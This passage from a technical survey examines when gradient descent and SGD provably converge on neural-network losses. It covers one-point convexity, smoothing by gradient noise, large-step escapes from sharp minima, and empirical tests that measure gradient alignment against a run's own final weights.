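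The distance to W̄ shrinks whenever the current loss is more than three times the loss at W̄. Summing over T steps, the distances cancel except for the first and last, and the average loss is at most

‖W₀ − W̄‖²/(ηT) + 3L(W̄).

To find a suitable W̄, they assume that some direction in weight space initially moves the prediction on every example towards its correct label at a rate of at least γ. This is weaker than assuming that the kernel's smallest eigenvalue is positive. Moving a distance of (2 log T)/γ in that direction brings the loss below 1/T, so GD's average training loss is of order 1/(γ²T), up to logarithmic factors.

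The required width is of order l¹⁶/γ⁸ up to logarithms, where l is now the number of layers. It depends on the number of examples only through logarithms, and on depth only polynomially. Li, Guo and colleagues quote an earlier theorem for smooth activations that needed a width of order 1/γ^(6l+4). However, l¹⁶/γ⁸ is about 4 × 10¹⁵ for three layers and γ = 0.1, and the weights still stay near their initial values. With this reference point, the proof no longer needs an exact minimum or a well-conditioned kernel, but it still needs near-linearity.

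### Few neurons on nearly orthogonal data

*Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data* (Dana, Pillaud-Vivien and Bach, 2025) requires very few neurons but assumes more about the data. It proves that about log n neurons are enough for gradient flow on both layers of a one-hidden-layer ReLU network to converge if the inputs are nearly orthogonal. Random inputs satisfy this condition with high probability if their dimension d is at least of order n².

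The proof bounds the PL ratio along the path the weights take. If the inputs are nearly orthogonal, this ratio stays positive as long as every example keeps at least one active neuron. A neuron is suitable for an example if, at the start, it is active on that example and its output weight has the same sign as the label. A random neuron meets both conditions with probability ¼, so with k neurons the probability that at least one of the n examples has no suitable neuron is at most n(¾)^k. Taking k = 4 log(n/δ) makes this less than δ. For 1,000 examples and a 1% chance of failure, that is 47 neurons.

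The rest of the proof shows that no example loses its last suitable neuron. Because the examples are nearly orthogonal, fitting one hardly disturbs the others. Dana and colleagues also assume that each neuron's output weight is initially at least as large as the norm of its input weights, which prevents the output weight from changing sign. The loss then falls exponentially at a rate of at least order 1/n, whatever the overall scale of the initial weights, and the network does not have to stay nearly linear.

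The network is still over-parameterised in the wide sense, since each neuron has d input weights and d is much larger than n. But the restriction on the data is severe. Ignoring constants, it would allow only about 28 examples for 784-pixel MNIST images, and real images are far from orthogonal. Dana and colleagues cite a theorem of Boursier and Flammarion that strongly correlated examples can prevent a network from fitting the data, because its neurons all turn in the same direction early in training. Dana and colleagues leave open whether the number of examples can grow in proportion to d instead of √d.

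## Losses smoothed by gradient noise, and the effect of large steps

One-point strong convexity can hold for a smoothed version of a loss even where it fails for the loss itself. Kleinberg, Li and Yuan (2018), in *An Alternative View*, use this to explain why SGD gets past local minima where GD stops. They keep a fixed reference point but average the loss over the noise in SGD's steps. Later work attributes part of the effect to the length of the steps rather than the noise.

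### SGD as gradient descent on a smoothed loss

Write the stochastic gradient as ∇f(x_t) + ω_t, where the noise ω_t has mean zero. An SGD step then consists of an exact gradient step to

y_t = x_t − η∇f(x_t)

and a random displacement to x_{t+1} = y_t − ηω_t. Kleinberg and colleagues follow the points y_t, which SGD never computes. The next one is

y_{t+1} = x_{t+1} − η∇f(x_{t+1}) = y_t − ηω_t − η∇f(y_t − ηω_t).

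Averaging over ω_t removes the middle term, which leaves

E y_{t+1} = y_t − η∇g_t(y_t), where g_t(y) = E f(y − ηω_t).

On average, y_t follows gradient descent on g_t, the loss averaged over a neighbourhood as large as the noise displacement. Individual steps scatter around this average, and g_t changes during training because the noise depends on the weights.

The averaging removes dips narrower than the noise displacement, because the slopes on their two sides cancel. In a wide minimum, most of the averaged points lie on the same side of the centre as y, so the slope towards the centre remains.

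Kleinberg and colleagues illustrate this with a roughly convex function of one variable that is covered in spikes and has its target at 0. They ran 100 trials from random starting points at each noise level. GD without noise stopped at many different local minima, and some runs still got stuck with weak noise. With moderate noise, the runs ended close to 0, most of them in [−1.5, 1.5]. With still more noise, SGD behaved like a random walk.

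A function of this type with a simple formula is

f(x) = ½x² + (1 − cos 100x)/100,

whose slope is x + sin 100x. It has 33 local minima between −1 and 1. GD with step size 0.01 from x = 3 stops at the outermost one, at about 0.99. Now add noise that is uniform on [−π, π]. The displacement ηω then covers exactly one ripple, so the ripples average out and the smoothed slope at y is y. The smoothed loss is one-point strongly convex around 0 with constant 1. Expanding the square as in the basic convergence proof shows that the root-mean-square distance of y_t from 0 eventually falls to about 0.22 or less.

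### The assumption and the theorem

The assumption is that for some c > 0 and all x and y = x − η∇f(x) in the domain,

⟨∇E f(y − ηω), y − x*⟩ ≥ c‖y − x*‖²,

where the average is over the noise at x. The theorem also assumes that f has an L-Lipschitz gradient, that the noise is never longer than r, and that η is below 1/(2L), c/L² and 1/(2c). With

λ = 2ηc − η²L² and b = η²r²(1 + ηL)²,

Kleinberg and colleagues show that

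E‖y_{t+1} − x*‖² ≤ (1 − λ)‖y_t − x*‖² + b.

Here λ is the contraction from the basic proof and b is the squared distance that the noise adds at each step. After log(λ‖y_0 − x*‖²/b)/λ steps, the expected squared distance to x* is at most 2b/λ. By Markov's inequality, the squared distance is then at most 20b/λ with probability at least 0.9. Azuma's inequality, which bounds sums of random steps, shows that the squared distance stays below a constant multiple of log(T) · b/λ over the next T steps. Both bounds hold together with probability at least one half.

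The limits on η put λ between ηc and 2ηc and keep (1 + ηL)² below 2.25. So b/λ is roughly ηr²/c, which has the same form as the error floor for SGD in the first section, and the radius of the final ball is proportional to r√(η/c).

### The final ball contains every bad minimum

The theorem is weaker than it looks. Suppose x₀ is a stationary point of f, for example a bad local minimum. Then x = y = x₀ is one of the pairs that the assumption covers. All the averaged points lie within ηr of x₀, where the gradient is at most Lηr, so the averaged gradient is no longer than that. But the assumption requires it to be at least c‖x₀ − x*‖. Hence

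‖x₀ − x*‖ ≤ Lηr/c.

The limits on η also imply λ < c²/L², which makes √(b/λ) larger than Lηr/c. Every local minimum the assumption allows therefore lies inside the final ball, even without the factor of 20. Outside the ball, the unsmoothed loss is one-point strongly convex with a constant of at least 0.77c, so the theorem does not prove that SGD escapes any local minimum.

In the ripple example, the theorem requires η < 0.0001. If the noise displacement still covers one ripple, the guaranteed radius is above 14, although all the local minima lie within distance 1 of the target. This bound is loose because the proof bounds the gradient's size by L times the distance to x*, which is a large overestimate for a spiky function. The bound of 0.22 instead uses the fact that the slope is never larger than |x| + 1, so the smoothing effect is real in this example even though the general theorem does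 not capture it.

### Limits on the step size

The inequality for x₀ also implies that SGD needs a step size η ≥ cD/(Lr) to smooth away a bad minimum at distance D from the target. With smaller steps, the noise displacement is too short and the assumption fails.

The step size η has an upper limit because large steps overshoot. Kleinberg and colleagues show that even a noiseless step along a well-aligned gradient increases the distance to x* if η is more than 2⟨∇f(x), x − x*⟩/‖∇f(x)‖². Noise lowers this limit, since in high dimensions most of the noise is perpendicular to the direction of x*.

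Reducing the step size in stages helps because small steps are safe once SGD is near the target. On the spiky function, some runs from random starts got stuck at a noise level of 0.15. The same level worked for runs that restarted inside [−1.5, 1.5], because the remaining traps lay outside that interval. Kleinberg and colleagues prove a two-stage result, in which SGD reaches the smaller second ball with probability at least one quarter if the assumption holds inside the first ball with a smaller step size and a larger c.

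Sato and Iiduka (2023), in *Using Stochastic Gradient Descent to Smooth Nonconvex Functions*, account for the batch size B. If τ² bounds the variance of a single example's gradient, SGD with step size η smooths the loss over a distance of about ητ/√B. Quadrupling the batch therefore reduces the smoothing as much as halving the step size. They also weaken an earlier condition for staged smoothing, requiring only PL and quadratic growth around a single minimiser instead of strong convexity of each smoothed loss near its minimum. For ½x² + ζ sin²x, the old condition holds up to ζ = 0.5 and the new one up to about 6.37, even though the unsmoothed function has additional local minima from about ζ = 2.3.

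Their convergence theorem has a similar problem with noise. When the gradient noise has finite variance, their bound on the error remaining after each stage is always larger than the accuracy the next stage requires. In both analyses, noise that smooths the loss over a distance ηr scatters the iterates over about r√(η/c), which is larger whenever ηc < 1.

### The experiments of 2018

Kleinberg and colleagues looked for the condition in two image classifiers, a ResNet with 34 layers and about 1.2 million parameters and a DenseNet with 100 layers and about 0.8 million. They trained each network five times on CIFAR-10 and five times on CIFAR-100, which contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. Each run lasted 300 epochs, or passes through the data. At the start of every epoch t, they computed the inner product of −∇f(x_t) with x_300 − x_t, the vector from the current weights to the final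 weights. This product was positive from epoch 5 onward in every run.

They then sampled 100 random points within distance 0.5 of one iterate per epoch, and the inner products were positive there too. The longest SGD steps were about this length, since the step size was 0.1 and gradient norms were below 5. A random displacement of this length changes each of a million weights by only about 0.0005, so this alone is a mild test. But the results were similar at points one actual SGD step away. The pattern did not hold for an older design, a VGG network with about a million parameters.

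These measurements use the final weights of each run as the target for that same run, which Kleinberg and colleagues call a "chicken-and-egg concern". To address it, they trained smaller networks of about 10,000 parameters on CIFAR-10. For each network, 50 runs shared their first 10 epochs and then continued with different random batches for 140 epochs. The runs' final weights were at least 40 apart. They compared the gradient at every epoch of every run with the direction of every run's final weights. The inner product failed to be positive in only 2 of 343,000 cases for the ResNet and in 0.1% of cases for the DenseNet.

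This shows that the gradients point towards a whole region that contains many endpoints. It doesn't show that the theorem's assumption holds, because the assumption needs a positive constant c over a whole domain, and the measurements give only the sign of the inner product along SGD's paths. The assumption also can't hold for all 50 endpoints on a domain that contains them because, as Kleinberg and colleagues note, between two such targets there are points whose negative gradient points towards only one of them. The next section covers larger studies that have since measured the bias that comes from using a run's own final weights.

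In a further experiment, training began at step size 0.1 and switched to smaller steps at different epochs. Runs that switched later ended with lower loss and farther from the initial weights. This fits the idea that large steps avoid poor minima, but it doesn't separate the effect of noise from that of step size, because reducing the step size also reduces the displacement caused by noise.

### Leaving a sharp minimum without noise

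A long enough step takes GD out of a sharp minimum without any noise. Mohtashami and colleagues assume one-point strong convexity with constant μ† in a small region around a bad minimum x†. The gradient at x is then at least μ†‖x − x†‖ long. If η > 2/μ†, the step is more than twice as long as the distance to x†, so by the triangle inequality

‖x⁺ − x†‖ ≥ η‖∇f(x)‖ − ‖x − x†‖ ≥ (ημ† − 1)‖x − x†‖.

With large steps, the factor ημ† − 1 is above 1, so the distance to x† grows geometrically until GD leaves the region. This growth follows from the same inequality that makes GD converge to x† when the steps are small.

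GD must then move towards a better minimum x* and not return. To guarantee this, Mohtashami and colleagues assume that, outside the region, the loss is one-point strongly convex around x* with constant μ* and has an L-Lipschitz gradient. They also assume that x* is far enough away. If the step size η satisfies 2/μ† < η ≤ μ*/L², GD from a random start converges to x* with probability 1.

Such a step size exists only if μ† > 2L²/μ*. The bad minimum must therefore be more than twice as sharp as anything around it, and more than 20 times as sharp if L/μ* = 10. The theorem also requires a single good reference point for everything outside the bad region, and no such point exists when the minima are connected.

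The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues does not cover any of these step sizes, because it requires η < 1/(2L), where L bounds the curvature of the whole loss. With steps that small, noiseless GD would converge to every minimum that Mohtashami and colleagues show it leaving with larger steps.

### Slope against curvature

Whether SGD escapes a minimum depends on the slope of the minimum's walls when steps are small, because noise has to push SGD up them, and on the curvature when steps are large. Mohtashami and colleagues construct a function of one variable with a wide bowl x² around 0 and a narrow basin around 4.1 with a curvature of 900. The narrow basin's inner wall has a slope of up to 360, while the slope in the bowl stays below 6. With small steps, noise strong enough to push SGD out of the basin also pushes it out of the bowl. With a step size η between 0.4 and 0.5, the basin is unstable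 because its curvature is far above 2/η, and moderate noise then carries SGD into the bowl, where it stays.

Their proof for small steps bounds only the chance of remaining in the basin for one more step, so it doesn't exclude an escape after a very long time. Wang and Rhee (2025), in *Global Dynamics of Heavy-Tailed SGDs in Nonconvex Loss Landscape*, explain how long this can take. If large noise values are very rare, as with Gaussian noise, the escape time grows exponentially as the step size shrinks. If the probability of noise larger than z falls only like z^(−α), with α > 1, SGD can escape in a few large jumps. When a cap on the step length means that an escape takes at least J jumps, the time is roughly of order

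1/η^(J(α−1)+1).

For α = 2 and η = 0.001, each additional jump makes the escape take about a thousand times longer. SGD therefore spends almost all its time in the widest minima. This result supports the view that SGD favours wide minima, but it depends on heavy-tailed noise and a cap on the length of each step.

Mohtashami and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 to separate the effects of noise and step size, and found that more noise did not replace large steps. They used each batch for ten steps of size 0.001, which displaces the weights about as randomly as one step of size 0.01. With momentum, this gave better results than ordinary SGD at 0.001 but worse results than SGD at 0.01. Without momentum, they compared step sizes of 0.005 and 0.05; repeating batches brought no improvement over ordinary small steps, and large steps still did better.

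They also ran full-batch GD from weights that SGD had reached with small steps. At step size 0.01, the loss rose sharply and then fell along a different path. GD stayed on that path after the step size returned to 0.001. This looks like an escape from a sharp minimum, but they don't report the curvature at the starting point, which would be needed to confirm it.

### One description of both effects

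Schmid and Murray (2026), in *Stochastic learning flow*, derive smoothing and instability from the same equations. They consider many SGD runs from nearly the same start, with mean weights m and covariance matrix C. For a small spread, the mean approximately follows GD on

L(m) + ½ Tr(C H(m)),

where L is the loss and H its Hessian. This is the second-order expansion of the loss averaged over the spread of the runs, so it is again a smoothed loss.

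Along a direction where the loss has curvature h, each noiseless step multiplies the variance by (1 − ηh)², so the variance grows if h > 2/η. Even a tiny initial variance therefore grows near a sharp minimum, and the smoothing term then pushes the mean towards lower curvature. Batch noise adds variance at any curvature, so it strengthens the smoothing even where large steps would be stable without it.

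For a small network that distinguishes two handwritten digits, the equations predicted the total variance to within 10% at low and moderate noise. They become inaccurate when the distribution of the weights is far from Gaussian. They predict when an escape begins but not where it ends. In a one-dimensional example, the predicted variance diverged, and Schmid and Murray had to restart the equations from simulated values.

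### When the minima are connected

In over-parameterised networks, GD can leave a sharp minimum by moving along the surface of minima. The parabola example from the last section, ½(y − x²)², shows how. At the minimum (x, x²), the largest Hessian eigenvalue, known as the sharpness, is 1 + 4x². With η = 0.5, GD can settle only where the sharpness is below 4. Started at (1, 1.01), near a minimum with sharpness 5, GD jumps back and forth across the parabola with growing amplitude, then settles at about (0.82, 0.67), where the sharpness is 3.7.

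MacDonald and Vidal (2026), in *Dynamics of Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Near a Manifold*, prove that this is typical of a class of over-parameterised least-squares problems that includes matrix factorisation. Near the flattest minima, GD oscillates along the sharpest direction and meanwhile moves along the surface of minima towards lower sharpness. Let λ* be the lowest sharpness:

- For η slightly below 2/λ*, GD converges exponentially to a minimum that is not quite the flattest.
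- For η = 2/λ*, it converges to a flattest minimum, but only at a polynomial rate.
- For η slightly above 2/λ*, it ends up jumping between two points on either side of a flattest minimum.

There is no fixed reference point here, because the minimum that GD approaches depends on the step size.

A flatter region isn't always better. In *Flatland*, Galli, Fox and colleagues (2026) ran full-batch GD with the largest steps at which it still converged. On some image classifiers, GD reached the lowest possible sharpness early in training and then stalled there with a high loss, apparently at saddle points. Limiting the step size let GD pass through slightly sharper regions and then train successfully.

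SGD's noise doesn't always favour flat minima either. In *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) solve a model with several linear layers and noisy labels, in the limit of small steps. Among the connected minima, SGD selects those where the gradient varies least between batches. These are the flattest minima if the label noise is equally strong in all output dimensions. If it isn't, SGD can move along the surface of minima to much sharper ones. In one experiment, this drift stopped when they switched to full-batch GD.

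## Trained networks measured against their own final weights

The convergence proofs require impractically wide networks, so researchers have measured the inequalities on trained networks instead. Nobody knows where the minima of a large network's loss are, so they usually use the final weights as the reference point. In these measurements, the negative gradient almost always points partly toward the final weights. But some of this alignment would appear even if the weights moved at random, because the reference point is where the run ended.

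### Two identical runs

In *No Wrong Turns*, Guille-Escuret and colleagues train each network twice. The first run serves only to find the final weights x_T. The second starts from the same weights and uses the same batches in the same order, so it retraces the first. At every step it records two ratios for the current stochastic gradient g_t:

⟨g_t, x_t − x_T⟩ / ‖x_t − x_T‖² and ‖g_t‖ / ‖x_t − x_T‖.

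If one-point strong convexity and the upper error bound held around x_T for these gradients, the first ratio would stay above μ and the second below L. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives the alignment cosine γ. Repeating the run avoids storing every gradient from the first run.

| Network and data | Alignment cosine | Steps to halve the distance | Steps in the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | mostly 0.0075 to 0.02 | 3,500 to 25,000 | 37,000 |
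| ResNet-50, ImageNet | mostly above 0.0018 | below 430,000 | 900,000 |
| Transformer, WikiText-2 | above 0.05 after the second epoch | below 550 | 37,000 |

The cosine was never negative on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet it was negative at a few steps in the first epoch and towards the end. (The last entry in the table assumes sequences of 35 tokens, the default in the PyTorch example that they adapted.)

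The third column is calculated from the best possible gradient step, which multiplies the distance to the final weights by √(1 − γ²). Halving that distance therefore takes about 1.39/γ² steps, or roughly 14,000 for a cosine of 0.01. On CIFAR-10 that is 71 passes through the data. A cosine of 0.01 corresponds to an angle of 89.4 degrees, so almost all of each gradient is perpendicular to the direction towards the final weights.

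A guaranteed linear rate also requires an upper limit L on the second ratio. The CIFAR-10 network fits its training data, so its gradients shrink as it approaches x_T, and both ratios stay roughly stable on average. The other two networks don't fit all their data, so their stochastic gradients remain large near x_T. Their second ratio therefore grows without limit, and no L exists. Of the three runs, only the one on CIFAR-10 could satisfy both inequalities.

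### Every run points towards its own end

With plain SGD, x_t − x_T is η times the sum of all gradients from g_t onwards. Hence

⟨g_t, x_t − x_T⟩ = η‖g_t‖² + η Σ_{i>t} ⟨g_t, g_i⟩.

The first term is always positive, because each step helps to determine where the run ends. Expanding the squared distance at every step and adding up over the run gives

Σ_t ⟨g_t, x_t − x_T⟩ = ‖x_0 − x_T‖²/(2η) + (η/2) Σ_t ‖g_t‖².

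The right side is positive for any vectors g_t, even if they are not gradients. So the inner product is positive on average in every run, and only its size and its sign at individual steps can provide information about the loss.

Guille-Escuret and colleagues illustrate the bias with a random walk. In a high-dimensional space, random steps are nearly perpendicular to one another, so the second term in the first formula is negligible. If all steps have the same length, the distance to the endpoint is √(T − t) step lengths, and the cosine is

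γ ≈ 1/√(T − t).

With 10,000 steps left, this is 0.01.

For the CIFAR-10 run, the formula gives 0.005 at the start, 0.007 halfway and 0.010 after three quarters. The measured values are somewhat higher at first, but the gradients of this network shrink as it fits the data. If the steps of a random walk shrink by a constant factor each time, the cosine stays almost constant until near the end. For example, if they shrink about sixfold in total over 37,000 steps, the cosine is 0.010 at the start and 0.018 after 90% of the run, both within the measured range.

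On ImageNet the step size followed a cosine schedule, which raises the random-walk baseline because the later steps are shorter. For gradients of constant length, the baseline is about 0.0017 at the start and 0.0031 halfway through. The measured cosine was above 0.0018 for most of the run and rose steadily, roughly as it would in a random walk.

The transformer is different. After the second epoch it had about 33,000 steps left, which gives a baseline of 0.0055, and the measured cosine was at least nine times that. The Adam optimiser, which rescales each coordinate of the gradient, does not explain the difference, since a fixed rescaling can only lower the baseline. Gradients from different times in this run must therefore share a direction.

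Even that does not show that the final point is a minimum. On a uniform slope, f(x) = −⟨a, x⟩, gradient descent moves in a straight line, so the cosine between each step and the direction to the final point is 1 wherever it stops, although f has no minimum.

The loss of both image classifiers fell, so their weights did not move at random. But cosines of this size could come either from steady progress towards a minimum or from choosing the endpoint as the target.

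### The replies

Guille-Escuret and colleagues argue that the bias is only part of the explanation, because the cosine of a random walk rises sharply towards the end, whereas the measured curves are nearly flat for most of training. This flatness rules out a walk with equal steps but not one with shrinking steps, as the CIFAR-10 example shows.

Different random seeds gave nearly the same cosines, but so would different random walks. Varying the length of training from 100 to 280 epochs also made little difference to the cosines until shortly before the end. This is better evidence, because a random walk with equal steps would start with a cosine 1.7 times larger in the shortest run than in the longest. But if the steps shrink as in the example above, the extra epochs add little to the total distance, and the difference at the start falls to about 8%.

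They also constructed two functions on which the cosine is sometimes negative. One is a convex loss with very noisy gradients:

Σ_i max(0, ⟨w, x_i⟩ − y_i)².

The other has no noise but many local minima:

‖w‖² + 100 Σ_i sin²(a_i w_i).

So the cosine isn't guaranteed to be positive at every step. But the random-walk baseline applies only where successive steps are nearly perpendicular, and the steps of noiseless gradient descent on the second function need not be.

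Two other findings also fit the baseline. The cosine seemed to grow with the square root of the batch size. At a fixed number of epochs, doubling the batch halves the number of steps, so the cosine of a random walk grows by √2 as well. The second finding concerns the step size that would bring the weights closest to x_T,

η* = ⟨g_t, x_t − x_T⟩ / ‖g_t‖².

On ImageNet, η* rose and then fell, much like the learning-rate schedules that practitioners use. Guille-Escuret and colleagues take this as a possible geometric justification for such schedules. But they had trained the network with a schedule of this kind, and in a random walk η* equals the step size used, so the schedule itself could have produced the pattern. On WikiText-2, η* fell even though the learning rate was fixed, so a schedule can't explain that fall.

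The same quantity would allow a sharper test. For plain SGD, η/η* is exactly the share of the inner product that comes from the current step's own effect on the final weights. A share well below 1 would show that later gradients align with the current one.

### Star-convex paths

An inequality that involves the loss is harder to satisfy by accident. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *SGD Converges to Global Minimum in Deep Learning via Star-convex Path*, tested whether

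Σ_k ⟨∇ℓ_k(x_k), x_k − x*⟩ ≥ Σ_k (ℓ_k(x_k) − ℓ_k(x*))

holds over each epoch, where ℓ_k is the loss on the batch at step k and x* is the final weight vector. This is quasar-convexity with θ = 1, summed over the epoch.

If the loss at x* is zero and each ℓ_k has an L-Lipschitz gradient, then ‖∇ℓ_k‖² ≤ 2Lℓ_k. Expanding the squared distance over the epoch then gives

‖x_end − x*‖² ≤ ‖x_start − x*‖² − 2η(1 − ηL) Σ_k ℓ_k(x_k).

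For η < 1/L, the weights are therefore never farther from x* at the end of an epoch than at its start.

The experiments used a fully connected network and variants of AlexNet and Inception, all trained without momentum, weight decay or batch normalisation. On MNIST the inequality held in every epoch for all three networks, and on CIFAR-10 it held after the first several epochs. It also held with the weights after 60, 80, 100 or 120 epochs as x*, when the loss was already close to zero.

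The step itself moves the weights towards their final values, which contributes η‖∇ℓ_k‖² to the left side of the inequality. This contribution is at most 2ηLℓ_k. When the step size is below 1/(2L), that is too small to satisfy the inequality, so the inequality holds only if later gradients add enough to the left side. With larger steps, the step's own contribution could be enough.

To prove that the weights converge to a global minimum, Zhou and colleagues need a stronger property, in which the inequality holds at every step and for every minimiser of that step's loss. Their experiments checked only one minimiser, the final weights. The stronger property is implausible when the minimisers form a curved set. For the loss ½(y − x²)², for example, it fails at every point above the parabola y = x².

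Measured against the final weights alone, most individual training steps on MNIST satisfied the inequality until the loss was practically zero. Far fewer steps satisfied it when the network was too small to reach zero loss. Zhou and colleagues say the property is about how the algorithm and the loss interact, "not about the landscape geometry".

### Full gradients and other endpoints

The bias is smaller if we compute the gradient over the whole training set instead of one batch. The step's effect on its own endpoint then adds only η‖∇f(x_t)‖² on average, which is much less than η‖g_t‖² when most of the stochastic gradient is noise.

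In *Loss landscape Characterization of Neural Networks without Over-Parametrization*, Islamov, Ajroldi and colleagues (2024) used full gradients in this way for a three-layer LSTM, a recurrent language model. On both WikiText-2 and Penn Treebank, the alignment with the final weights was negative during the first part of training. They conclude that the aiming condition fails, but the measurement doesn't strictly prove this, because aiming refers to the nearest minimum and the final weights may be a different minimum.

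Their second measurement, of the PL condition, needs no reference point in weight space. The LSTM's loss could satisfy the condition only with a constant λ as small as 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷. They used the final loss in place of the unknown minimum f*, which can only make the estimate too large. Even if the gradient were 1-Lipschitz, PL with these constants would guarantee only that gradient descent halves the gap to the minimum loss within 7 to 70 million steps.

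The bias disappears if the reference point comes from an independent run. For two independent random walks, the average inner product between a step of one and the direction of the other's endpoint is zero. Kleinberg and colleagues came close to this by comparing 50 runs with one another's endpoints, though only for small networks.

Tran, Zhang and Cutkosky (2024), in *Empirical Tests of Optimization Assumptions in Deep Learning*, also take x* from a previous run, and estimate the full gradient with large batches. They measure the convexity ratio

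Σ_t ⟨∇F(x_t), x_t − x*⟩ / Σ_t (F(x_t) − F(x*)),

which is the quasar-convexity constant θ averaged over the run. Convexity would make it at least 1, and a smaller positive value weakens the usual bounds by a factor of 1/θ.

- **ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.** The ratio was above 1 with the AdamW optimiser and always above 0.5 with SGD and momentum.
- **BERT, a language model.** It was between 0.1 and 1 with both optimisers.
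- **GPT-2, another language model.** It was negative with both.
- **ResNet-18 on ImageNet.** It gave no support for convexity either.

The more independent the two runs were, the more of the bias this removes. Guille-Escuret and colleagues found that cosines on ImageNet were almost always positive, and the contrast with their result is what one would expect if much of that alignment came from the choice of endpoint. The two studies also differ in architecture and training settings, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

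| Study | Gradient | Reference point | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guille-Escuret and colleagues | one batch | end of the same run | almost always positive |
| Zhou and colleagues | one batch | end of the same run, or a late epoch | at least the loss, summed over an epoch, after early training |
| Islamov and colleagues | full | end of the same run | negative early on, for LSTMs |
| Tran and colleagues | large batch | end of a previous run | positive for CIFAR-10 and BERT, negative for GPT-2 |

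Tran and colleagues also tested the standard argument for non-convex losses, which assumes that each step goes downhill and is short enough for the gradient to change little. If that assumption holds, the gradient at the new point, measured on a fresh batch, should have a negative inner product with the step just taken. The average inner product was positive in every deep learning experiment except GPT-2 on one data set, where it became positive once they shuffled the data.

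A positive value means that the step went past the lowest point along its direction, though the loss may still have fallen. On a quadratic with curvature h, a noiseless gradient step overshoots when ηh > 1 but still lowers the loss as long as ηh < 2. Proofs that require η < 1/L, including Zhou and colleagues', do not cover such steps.

### The α-β condition

Islamov and colleagues propose a weaker condition that allows bad local minima. Let ℓ_i be the loss on example i, m_i its lowest possible value, and p the minimiser of the average loss f nearest to x. The condition requires constants α > β > 0 such that, for every example,

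⟨∇ℓ_i(x), x − p⟩ ≥ α(ℓ_i(x) − ℓ_i(p)) − β(ℓ_i(x) − m_i).

Averaging over the examples and rearranging gives

⟨∇f(x), x − p⟩ ≥ (α − β)(f(x) − f*) − βσ²,

where σ² is the average of ℓ_i(p) − m_i, the loss that remains because no single set of weights is best for every example. If the network can fit all examples perfectly, σ² = 0 and the averaged inequality is the aiming condition with θ = α − β. Otherwise the gradient may point away from p when the loss is close enough to its minimum. At a stationary point the left side is zero, so a bad local minimum can exceed f* by at most βσ²/(α − β).

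For SGD with a step size η ≤ (α − β)/(2L), Islamov and colleagues prove that the smallest expected gap during the first K steps is at most

D²/(ηK(α − β)) + 2Lησ²/(α − β) + 2βσ²/(α − β),

where D is the initial distance to the set of minimisers. More steps reduce the first term and smaller steps the second, but nothing reduces the third. It is twice the largest gap that the condition allows at a bad local minimum. So the theorem doesn't show that SGD escapes any of them, a weakness it shares with Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem on smoothed losses. It also gives up the linear rate.

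The condition constrains very little unless β is specified. Islamov and colleagues prove that a two-layer ReLU network with a logistic loss and weight decay satisfies it on any bounded set, for some β and α = β + 1, without over-parameterisation. But their argument works for practically any loss. If no minimiser of f is optimal for any single example, then every ℓ_i(p) − m_i is at least some c > 0, and a large enough β makes the right side smaller than every value of the left side on the set. With such a β, the theorem guarantees nothing, because the last term of its bound exceeds the largest gap on the whole set.

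The evidence therefore depends on how small α and β can be in practice. Islamov and colleagues searched for pairs that worked at every step of several training runs, and found some for every architecture they tried, including residual networks, the LSTM and language models with up to 160 million parameters. For image classifiers, the smallest workable values rose and then fell as the networks became wider, and tended to fall with depth. The checks used gradients on single batches and the final weights of the same run, so the bias makes the condition easier to satisfy. Islamov and colleagues acknowledge that they could verify the condition only along the paths of particular optimisers.

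### Loss curves that look convex

Bu, Xu and Mao (2026), in *Convex Dominance in Deep Learning I*, test a consequence of convexity instead of the inequality itself. For SGD on a convex loss with bounded gradients, there is a known upper bound on the loss after any number of steps, given the sequence of step sizes. For common schedules in which the step size decays to zero, the bound at the end of T steps has the form

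L_∞ + a/(ηT) + bη,

where η is the peak step size. The best η is then proportional to 1/√T, and so is the remaining gap to L_∞.

The original bound contains the distance to the minimiser and the size of the gradients. Bu and colleagues replaced these with constants fitted to the loss curve. For a ResNet-18 on ImageNet and for GPT-2, they fitted the constants on half of the iterations and predicted the loss on the other half. After a short initial period, the predictions explained at least 95% of the variation. The predictions also reproduced the sudden drop in loss when the step size starts to decay. The resulting scaling law extrapolates to training runs up to 80 times longer and models up to 70 times larger.

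These predictions are useful but give only weak evidence about the direction of the gradient. Bu and colleagues note that their bound needs convexity only along the optimisation path, but a curve with fitted constants can match the loss even where the loss is not convex along that path. Tran and colleagues' negative convexity ratio for GPT-2, though measured on different data, suggests that this happens. The fitted rate of 1/√T is also slower than the 1/T rate that SGD with suitably decreasing step sizes would achieve under one-point strong convexity and a Lipschitz gradient.

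### From a path to a region

The convergence proof uses the one-point inequality only at the points that gradient descent visits, so the inequality only has to hold along that path. But we can check this only after the run has ended, when we already know that the weights reached x_T. To predict what happens from another starting point or with another step size, we need the inequality to hold in a region.

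Measurements at a finite set of points cannot establish that convergence guarantees apply to a network. In their earlier paper on the optimality of gradient descent, Guille-Escuret and colleagues checked that the points and gradients from a ResNet-18 run on CIFAR-10 satisfy the restricted secant inequality and the upper error bound. It follows that some function satisfies both inequalities everywhere and has the same gradients at these points, and they conclude that the guarantees apply to the network. But the network's loss need not match that function at other points. A run with a different step size would visit other points, where the network may have quite different gradients.

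*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) provides some evidence about the region between the final weights of several networks, known as their convex hull. Yunis trained copies of a network that shared the early part of training and then continued with different batches, and took random weighted averages of their final weights. If the copies separated late enough, though often long before the loss had converged, these averages almost always had a lower training loss than the nearest copy's final weights. Random perturbations of the final weights almost always had a higher loss.

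The endpoints were about as far from one another as from the point where the runs separated, so the region was not small. For a small image classifier with 300 endpoints, the hull extended substantially in nearly all of its 299 possible dimensions.

The loss still wasn't convex in every direction, since the Hessian almost always had negative eigenvalues, although they were small compared with the positive ones. Their relative size did not change noticeably at the point in training after which the copies ended in the same low-loss region. The loss between two alternative updates from the same weights also looked convex almost throughout, so neither local measurement indicated when such a region would form.

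SGD in a noisy, strongly convex bowl would produce the same pattern, because the runs would stop at different points on its sides and their averages would lie closer to the bottom. A connected valley of minima could also produce it if noise left the endpoints on the valley's walls. The centre of the hull could serve as a fixed reference point in the bowl, but only a nearest-minimum condition could hold in the valley. Comparing full gradients at random points of the hull with the direction towards its centre would help distinguish the two cases.
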